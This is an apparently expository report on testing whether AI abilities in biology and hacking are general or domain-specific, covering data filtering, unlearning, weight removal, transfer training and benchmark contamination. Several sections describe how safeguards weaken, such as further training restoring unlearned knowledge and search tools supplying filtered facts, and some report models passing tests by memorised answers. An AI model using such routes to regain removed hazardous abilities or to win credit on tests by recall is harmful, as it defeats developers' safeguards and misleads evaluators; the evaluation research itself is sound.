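Larger experiments are unlikely to come from universities. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow, and that AI companies could do it but disclose very little. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weights model, but an experiment would also need an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

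### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model might fail a biology question because it lacks a fact or because it lacks the skill to use one. O'Brien and colleagues studied this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

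The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to extract information from a technical passage, even one about a hazardous subject. That ability is general by the training criterion. Shilov and colleagues expect models with deleted weights to behave the same way.

This is a modest skill, however. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Someone growing a virus needs help with harder problems, such as working out why a culture died even though every step seemed to go as planned. To test this, an evaluator could give filtered and unfiltered models the same reference material and ask both to diagnose a failed experiment. If the filtered model did as well, its troubleshooting skill would be general. If it did worse, that would suggest the unfiltered model had learned more than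 facts from the papers that were filtered out. None of these studies included such a test.

The open-book result makes filtering less reassuring as a safeguard, since a model with a search tool can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, in which case the model may not add much. Their argument seems right for a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less convincing if the useful information is scattered over hundreds of papers that the model can read in an afternoon.

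Another limitation of these experiments is that they removed knowledge that may be relatively easy to filter out. A typical WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vector can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Answering it depends on recalling a single fact, which probably appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge of this kind, but not for *propensities* such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. Other researchers have had trouble filtering out such propensities.

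Long-horizon planning probably resembles a propensity in this respect, though it is not one. A model can learn to break a project into steps from cookbooks, software manuals and accounts of military campaigns, and removing virology papers would hardly affect that. Tests that rely on recall therefore measure the abilities most likely to look domain-specific. A chance-level WMDP-Bio score is good evidence that a model lacks certain facts, but the model might still be useful to someone who already has them.

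### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Genome models learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. For safety, the developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The model therefore offers a rare chance to study the exclusion of hazardous data outside language models.

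Descriptions of the exclusion are sometimes too broad. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) states that Evo 2's training data contain no viral genomes, and it uses viruses to test the model out-of-distribution. But *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes that the data include bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. An evaluator who tested Evo 2 on a mixture of viruses might credit it with generalising to an unseen class when it had only done well on phages.

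*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined sequences from eukaryotic viruses, which Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data. It concluded that excluding data is not a durable safeguard for such models. A biological model can therefore perform poorly on an excluded class at release and still be close to competence, because much of what it learned from other organisms also applies to viruses. The training criterion would classify the ability as domain-specific, which is accurate but could give a false sense of security.

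Comparing existing models is a way to study the effect of viral data without training new ones. *ViroBench* (2026) groups DNA models by whether their training data covered many kinds of virus, only phages, or no viruses. It tests how well they identify a virus's taxonomic group and its host. These models also differ in design and size, so a performance gap between the groups may not come from the viral data.

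*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner design. It compares filtered and unfiltered protein models of the same size, up to 3 billion parameters, on sequences from non-viral sources, from viruses in general and from viruses that infect humans. Retroviruses copy themselves into their hosts' DNA, so a host's own sequences can contain retroviral material even after a developer has removed every virus. The study repeats part of its analysis without retroviruses, which matters because they account for 926 of its 1,461 sequences from viruses that infect humans.

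These tests mostly measure how well a model predicts or classifies sequences. A model that does this well for viral sequences may still be unable to design a working virus, so neither success nor failure on these tests is enough to determine how dangerous the model is.

### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Because training a second model is expensive, researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called *unlearning*. WMDP, released in 2024, became a standard test for it. The best-known method from that work, RMU, trains a model further so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside the network while activity on ordinary text changes little. If the WMDP score then fell while general scores stayed about the same, the model appeared to have lost a separable body of knowledge.

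Later work made that conclusion hard to defend. Shilov and colleagues found that further training restores a removed ability much more readily after RMU than after filtering. This is probably because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place and interferes with the model's access to it.

A low WMDP score after filtering is therefore evidence that the knowledge came from the filtered documents. If the score is low after unlearning, it may show only that the method disrupted the model's answers on that subject, which is little evidence of how the model learned them. WMDP scores also tend to rise with general scores across models, so the benchmark does not measure hazardous knowledge alone.

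### One mechanism for many kinds of harmful text

Removing weights can appear to support the opposite conclusion, that dangerous ability is general. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that models use when they comply with harmful requests. They worked mainly with three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, all larger than any language model of known size in the filtering studies.

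For each weight *w*, they calculated

score = *w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

where ℓ is the model's loss on a harmful response and ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the rate at which that loss changes with *w*. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful response less likely, so the weight helps to produce it. The researchers took the weights with the strongest effect, excluded any that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

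Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful responses. Removing weights identified using only requests for malware also reduced responses containing hate speech or instructions for physical harm. General scores fell only modestly, with the largest drop in following instructions.

The experiment measured whether a model produces harmful text. It is not evidence that models have a single general capability for causing harm, which would make a high hacking score a reason for concern about biology. An automated classifier scored each response for willingness and for specific, relevant content. Nobody ran the malware to see if it worked, and the test categories did not include planning a biological experiment or breaking into a network.

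The abilities that remained after the removal also count against that reading. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and they did about as well as before on programming tests. A model that kept the mechanism could still be too poor a programmer to write malware that runs. Orgad and colleagues also tried to isolate factual knowledge with the same method and failed, which suggests that knowledge is organised differently from the tendency to produce harmful answers.

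The shared mechanism may be largely a product of safety training. It was much easier to separate from useful abilities in models that had learned to refuse harmful requests than in models that hadn't. Across training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, the separation emerged gradually, especially once developers began training the model to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for both malware and hate speech, so it could plausibly lead the model to handle them alike internally.

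This mechanism is closer to a propensity, in the sense used for evaluations, than to competence at a task. It isn't purely a propensity, though. When the researchers also prevented the altered models from refusing, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so they had lost more than the willingness to answer. An evaluator deciding whether to rerun the biology tests after a high hacking score should give this mechanism little weight.

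### Hacking and ordinary code

Biology suits removal experiments because much of the hazardous knowledge is in documents that a filter can recognise. Hacking is harder to remove. To exploit a buffer overflow, a model has to understand how programs use memory, and it can learn that from programming textbooks and millions of harmless programs.

Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on 40 million tokens from research papers on security, networking and operating systems, but left 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code in the general training data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting text from such papers. This is no evidence that a model would lose the ability to find a flaw in a program, and theirs, with 800 million parameters, probably had little of that ability to begin with.

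A wider filter might remove all code. If the model could then no longer hack, the result would show only that hacking requires programming, which is already known. Removing all code would also ruin the model for most customers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a hazardous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

If the ability survived a narrow filter, that would still show that ordinary code is enough to teach hacking. But the filter would have to be very thorough, because programmers discuss security flaws in bug reports, code comments and software update notes.

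Current models learn to hack partly from text and partly from practice during reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues don't know how such later training would affect the separation they achieved. Practice at long technical tasks may have helped the models that broke through AISI's Zero Energy network more than anything they read about security. A removal experiment would have to leave out the hacking documents and the hacking practice, then compare the resulting model with one trained on both.

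## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

Besides removing a domain from a model's training, researchers can train a finished model further in one domain and test whether its performance changes in others. A change caused by this training is called *transfer*. If training a model to fix software bugs also makes it better at troubleshooting virology experiments, the training has strengthened something that both tasks require.

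Researchers start with a base model, meaning the model as it stands before the extra training. They test it in domains A, B and C, train it in A, and test it again. *Positive transfer* is a rise in B or C, *forgetting* is a fall, and *no transfer* means that any change is too small to tell apart from chance. In this invented example, the extra training consists only of bug fixing and each test has 500 tasks:

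| Test | Base model | After training | Change in points | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 40% | 60% | +20 | The training worked |
| Hacking | 20% | 29% | +9 | Positive transfer |
| Virology troubleshooting | 30% | 31% | +1 | No transfer |
| Persuasion | 50% | 42% | −8 | Forgetting |

With 500 tasks, chance alone can move a score by five or six points, so the one-point gain in virology isn't evidence of improvement. The bug-fixing result in the first row matters because a model that hadn't improved at bug fixing would have had little to transfer.

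Positive transfer is fairly good evidence that two domains share an ability, though that ability may only be giving answers in the format a test requires. A lack of transfer is weaker evidence that the domains are separate, because the base model may already have had whatever general skill the training could teach. Forgetting is the hardest result to interpret, because a model that has stopped following a test's instructions gets the same low score as one that has lost the skill.

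### Coding practice and the habit of finishing

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these the model had to change a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the result passed, but on the software projects the model earned nothing if it broke a working feature. Training made about one pass through the tasks and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

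The researchers then used six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks:

| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
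| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Yes | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, and the largest gain is from 1 to 5 tasks out of 20. The evidence is much stronger when the results are pooled. The researchers counted Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one benchmark, and the pooled p-value was below 0.001. For the newer benchmarks alone, it was 0.004. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the model can't have learned answers to the newer benchmarks from its extra training.

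Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work", and that the base model already had most of the domain knowledge. Their best evidence comes from DeepSWE. In their own run, the base model failed 83 of its tasks, but in the median failure it still passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. One task had 20 requirements, including that two functions belong to a particular software component. The base model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed all 137.

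Another task was to write a program that solved a two-dimensional physics problem. The base model treated the problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data that relied on the same assumption. The trained model tested its program on a problem it had constructed with a known two-dimensional solution, although the training tasks included nothing on equations of this kind.

This explanation is plausible, but the examples come from tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed. Anyone comparing the two attempts would probably find better habits in the successful one, whatever caused the improvement. The near-miss figures also cover only DeepSWE. The base model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, and the study doesn't report how close it came. The researchers work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing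 that the tasks teach something broad.

All six benchmarks test coding or other command-line work, which is the bigger limitation for an evaluator. The model improved on much longer jobs and with supporting software it hadn't used in training. That is good evidence of generality within computer work, but it doesn't show whether the same habits would help someone plan a biological experiment. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, but the study gives no separate score for them.

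### From office work to software

An earlier study by the same group tested transfer between less similar domains. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, such as scheduling, web research and reconciling spreadsheets. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. If the two runs are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.5 to 10 points. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 for the same trained model, without an interval.

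Training also changed how the model worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average amount of code it added fell from 416 lines to 112. Its approach to office work changed in a similar way. When asked to reconcile a library's history books, the base model relied on an extract of 44 books without checking whether it covered the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue before using its extract.

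This is the clearest evidence here of an improvement carrying over from one domain to another, but it comes from one model and one training run. Ritchie and colleagues accept that broader changes, such as greater persistence, could explain part of the gain. They also didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of software work. That copy might have improved by much more than six points, which would mean that most of what the model could still learn about programming was specific to programming.

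### The same mathematics, opposite effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. One was Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, and the other was Gemma-3, with 12 billion. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on 8. The table gives some of the scores, in percent:

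| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma-3 before | Gemma-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
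| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Some of the eight reversals are tiny, but on four tests both models moved by more than four points. Training on mathematics appeared to improve planning in Qwen3 but slightly harm it in Gemma-3, so an evaluator with results from only one model would reach a different conclusion depending on which model it was. This is a problem because planning is one of the abilities most likely to connect hacking with biology.

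Although the two models were trained on identical data, this is not a clean comparison, because Qwen3 started as a raw pretrained model and Gemma-3 had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen3's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, more likely because the model learned to answer in the expected form than because mathematics training improved its reading comprehension. Gemma-3 also improved little at mathematics itself. Its scores on the four mathematics tests changed by −0.2 to 4.4 points, compared with 6.3 to 18.8 for Qwen3, so it had less improvement to transfer to other domains.

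Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply even to well-matched models. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. In a simplified mathematical model of long training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works on a new task becomes

π₀(S ∩ M) ÷ π₀(S)

Here π₀ is the probability that the base model chooses a strategy from a given set, M is the set of strategies that work on the new task, and S is the set that training favours for that task. Training leaves the relative probabilities of the strategies in S unchanged and reduces the probability of all others to zero.

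Suppose there are four strategies for a scheduling task, of which only B and C work, and training on mathematics leaves a model using only A and B, in the same proportions to each other as before. One model initially uses A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, so it chooses a working strategy 60% of the time before training and 33% (20 ÷ 60) afterwards. Another initially uses A 10% of the time, B 30%, C 10% and D 50%, so its use of working strategies rises from 40% to 75% (30 ÷ 40). The same training has caused forgetting in the first model and positive transfer in the second, though neither has learned a new strategy.

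The formula could explain the opposite results, but there is little evidence that it does, because the researchers compared strategies only in Qwen3's answers. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as the theory predicts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been rare in the base model or entirely new.

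Training on mathematics also lowered Qwen3's scores by about eight points on each of two tests of refusing harmful requests. Gemma-3 lost less than two points on each. Refusal is a propensity rather than a capability, so a developer who trains a model in a harmless domain may need to recheck the model's safeguards as well as its capabilities.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training agents, models that act step by step, in one simulated environment usually made them worse in others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 150 steps and repeated each experiment three times. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments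 fell.

Training on similar tasks did little to prevent a drop in scores. The laboratory tasks require much the same handling of objects as the household tasks, yet household training cut the laboratory score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on the box puzzle cut it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues found that agents kept more of their other skills when the training environment gave them a lot of information to process and required long plans. The evidence for this correlation is weak because it comes from only four environments.

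They therefore tested the first factor directly, by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training. In the household, for example, the text might mention that a wall was blue. After training in the shop with such details added, the agent scored 25.8% on household tasks, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before any shop training. This small change to the environment turned forgetting into what looks like modest positive transfer. An evaluator therefore can't treat the amount of transfer between shopping and housework as a fixed property of the two domains.

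### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Two studies from 2025 encouraged the belief that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation (training a model to reproduce example answers). By Cheng and colleagues' account, Chu, Zhai and colleagues found in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models trained by reinforcement learning performed better with changed rules and unfamiliar images. Huan, Li and colleagues found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reinforcement learning transferred more broadly than imitation and caused less forgetting. If this were always true, an evaluator could expect broader capabilities in models whose developers relied on reinforcement learning.

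Cheng and colleagues also trained models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma-3 got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen3 got worse on 10. Reinforcement learning also lowered 10 of Gemma-3's scores, but by much less, and it lowered only 6 of Qwen3's. Reinforcement learning may have done less harm because it can strengthen any of a model's own strategies that reach the right answer, while imitation strengthens only those in the examples. The example solutions may also have suited Qwen3 better because they came from a related model.

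Imitation still did better than reinforcement learning on some tests. It raised Qwen3's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 42.4% to 56.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 47.3%.

Some of the apparent forgetting after imitation may be an artifact of the test rather than a loss of ability. The two models' scores on the Science test fell from 42.2% and 36.7% to exactly zero, but training on mathematics probably didn't erase all their scientific knowledge. The test limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and the models, which had learned to write out long solutions, may have reached the limit before they finished reasoning. An evaluator would have to try a longer limit, and perhaps a different prompt, before concluding that the models had lost the capability.

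The order of training also matters. Liu and colleagues gave one version of their agent an imitation stage that covered every environment except the box puzzle. When this version was later trained in the shop, its household score fell from 21.9% to 17.0%, while the score of the version without that stage fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. But its puzzle score also fell, from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's hardly changed.

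The office-work model was also first trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so its transfer can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Knowing which training method a developer used therefore helps little in predicting how general a capability will be.

### From ordinary code to hacking

No published study seems to have trained a large current model on ordinary code alone and measured its hacking ability before and after, which would be the most useful version of this experiment for cybersecurity. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had trained for software engineering, on three sets of capture-the-flag exercises. The 32-billion-parameter model solved an average of 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The smaller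 model solved none, compared with 10.8% for its general-purpose counterpart.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills don't transfer to security, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The developers of SWE-agent-LM started from a coding version of Qwen2.5, and the study doesn't give that version's hacking score, so the software training could have raised or lowered the score. The smaller model's failures are also weak evidence, since it often didn't follow the instructions at all.

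Zhuo and colleagues then trained all these models on the same 9,464 simulated hacking attempts, and the gap almost disappeared at each size. The small models scored 16.7% and 16.8%, and the large ones 26.3% and 27.9%. SWE-agent-LM's low starting scores therefore poorly predicted what the models could do after modest further training, which anyone with access to the weights could carry out.

In the other direction, *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that training a model to write secure code also improved its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general software engineering. Secure coding is itself a kind of programming, though, so the two domains overlap.

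Results from training on a mix of domains can't show which material produced or preserved which skill. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model that largely kept its general skills, but security made up only a little over a quarter of the two million examples in its first stage of extra training, and mathematics and coding made up about a third. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on 164,269 recorded attempts at tasks, and the models' average success on capture-the-flag exercises rose by 10.49%. Of those attempts, 28,177 were at ordinary coding tasks and the rest were at security and hardware tasks.

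Clean experiments may also become harder to run, because some developers now train directly on security tasks, so hacking is not a new domain for their models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model must trigger a specified flaw in real software, using a source with tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The missing experiment would also help with the dispute over how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got its hacking skill.

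### What extra training adds to a large model

Most of these findings come from short training runs in a single domain. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi for 108 rounds of practice, and Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps. Frontier developers train on many kinds of task, so practice in one domain could restore what practice in another had weakened. Patterns of transfer also differed between Qwen3 and Gemma-3, so one model's pattern may not appear in another.

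The test domain is also rarely new to the model. Qwen3.5's pretraining data presumably included an enormous amount of code, so its gain on SWE-Bench Pro after training on office work suggests that the training helped it use programming knowledge it already had. Ritchie and colleagues interpret the result the same way. In a domain where a model had almost no knowledge, the same training might have no effect. Researchers could test this by giving identical office training to two models, one of which had biology filtered out of its pretraining data, and checking whether both improved at planning biology experiments.

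Better use of existing knowledge can still make a model more dangerous, but how much more depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. On 60 competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, mathematics training roughly doubled Qwen3's average success rate on a single attempt, from 14% to 29%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base and trained models each solved 50 of the 60.

The number of attempts allowed can determine whether training appears to help or hurt performance in another domain. On the BoxNet reasoning task, mathematics training lowered Gemma-3's single-attempt success rate from 9.1% to 7.3%, which looks like forgetting. With 1,024 attempts, the same training raised the success rate from 16% to 30%. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can easily check thousands of attempts, while someone growing a virus may manage only a few. An evaluator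 looking for transfer to hacking should therefore allow far more attempts than one looking for transfer to laboratory work.

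## Tests on tasks the model has not seen

Transfer experiments require a model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for the most capable models. An evaluator who can only send prompts can still apply the behavioural criterion by giving the model tasks it can't have seen in training and measuring how far its score falls. The main difficulty is finding tasks that really are new to the model.

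### Benchmark answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. AI companies used the benchmark as a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

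OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter anyway, along with roughly the right release of the software.

They then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its prompts to find out what each remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for at least some items. Claude recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini needed only the task's ID.

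OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memory added to anyone's score. For scale, 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

Faulty items made the problem worse. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. The benchmark therefore partly rewarded memory on its hardest items, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass tests that a good programmer would fail.

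OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks there, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken too, some because they reject correct fixes and others because they accept incomplete ones. The office-work experiment measured its gain on SWE-Bench Pro, but both of its scores came from the same tasks, so the broken tasks are more likely to have obscured the gain than to have created it. Broken tasks are a bigger problem for anyone who reads a single low score as a sign of narrow ability.

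### Reworded and renumbered questions

The simplest precaution is to change the surface details of existing questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, though the strongest models lost very little. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores much more, by up to 65%.

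A lower score on the altered questions suggests that a model had partly memorised the originals or learned a pattern that depended on their wording. But the altered questions may also be harder. Larger numbers make arithmetic more error-prone, and an added irrelevant sentence can mislead a reader who has never seen the original.

One way to separate these causes is to run both versions on a model that can't have seen the originals. Suppose the model under test scores 90% on the originals and 78% on the altered versions, while an older model, trained before the originals came out, scores 70% and 62%. The excess drop is

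(90 − 78) − (70 − 62) = 4 points

The other 8 points are probably due to harder questions. These numbers are invented, and the subtraction is rough because a point at 90% may not mean the same as a point at 70%. Subtracting is still better than attributing all 12 points to memory.

### Changed rules and longer puzzles

Evaluators can go further by changing a rule that the training data almost always follow. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks, each with a normal version and a version with a changed rule. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the normal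 ones.

The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood each new rule, because a model that misunderstood the rule would fail whether or not it had the skill. Lack of practice could still explain the drop in performance. A person who adds fluently in base 10 is slow and makes mistakes in base 9, even if they haven't merely memorised sums. So the drop is good evidence that the skill depended on familiar conditions, but weaker evidence that the models had no general method.

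A 2025 dispute concerned puzzles that grew longer while their rules stayed the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the prompt contained the solution method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training.

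Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author and which he later described as something of a joke. Two of its objections were serious. First, solving a Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the answer would take more than 300,000 tokens, far beyond the 64,000-token limit. Second, the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the test had marked models wrong for not solving them.

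*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) then reran both puzzles. When the river crossings included only solvable cases, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so output limits didn't fully explain the failures. These results contradict the original claim of a general collapse, but a narrower claim that models struggle with long, exact procedures still holds, at least for models of that period.

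These studies are now mainly useful for their methods. More recent benchmarks routinely include altered puzzles. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage river crossing in which weight limits make the textbook answer wrong.

### Items newer than the training data

Evaluators can also use only items that appeared after the developer stopped collecting training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorted programming problems by release date and found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on problems published after August 2023. A sudden fall at the cutoff is better evidence than a low average that a model had seen the earlier problems, since problems don't usually become harder all at once. A gradual decline could have other causes, such as newer problems being harder or using software the model has never encountered.

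OpenAI took this approach with hacking. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

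Recent disclosure makes it unlikely that Astra copied published attacks, but people have attacked V8 and written about it for years. Slay the Spire 2, a game that OpenAI mentions in another context, is also less new than its release date suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the game, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years and the sequel presumably plays much like it.

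Cutoff dates can also be misleading, because a developer may add newer material in the later stages of training. The method won't work for later models, since the 20 flaws are new only to models trained before the summer of 2026.

### Private items

Test designers can keep a test from going out of date by keeping its items secret. If they publish some items and hold back others of similar difficulty, a model that does better on the published ones has probably seen them. But the two sets are never perfectly matched, so an evaluator needs to know how big a gap to expect from a model that has seen neither.

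GIM provides a rare measurement of how much scores on public and private problems can differ without contamination. It has 820 original problems, 615 now public and 205 private, but all of them were private when Patel and colleagues tested the models on their leaderboard, so contamination cannot explain any gap between the two sets. Across 47 combinations of model and settings, the typical gap was 0.13 on an ability scale where the leaderboard spanned about 3, and one in twenty exceeded about 0.45. If a future model scored 0.3 higher on the public problems than on the private ones, that alone would be weak evidence of contamination.

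Keeping test items secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones, though. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two reasoning tests from ARC Prize, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Official scores come from private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, from Nvidia, generated its own puzzles and trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on them.

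Larger developers can do the same with millions of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test in the series, argues that this has happened to the first two, whether or not developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits but no key to the colours they stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. The model had evidently learned a lot from ARC material, although this doesn't mean it had seen the private puzzles.

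ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In Chollet's terms, that score could reflect broad generalisation or only local generalisation from a very large number of similar puzzles, and testing on the private set can't establish which.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its invented games

ARC Prize responded by setting up a small game studio. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 short puzzle games that its designers invented for the test. Each game is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but is not told the rules or the goal.

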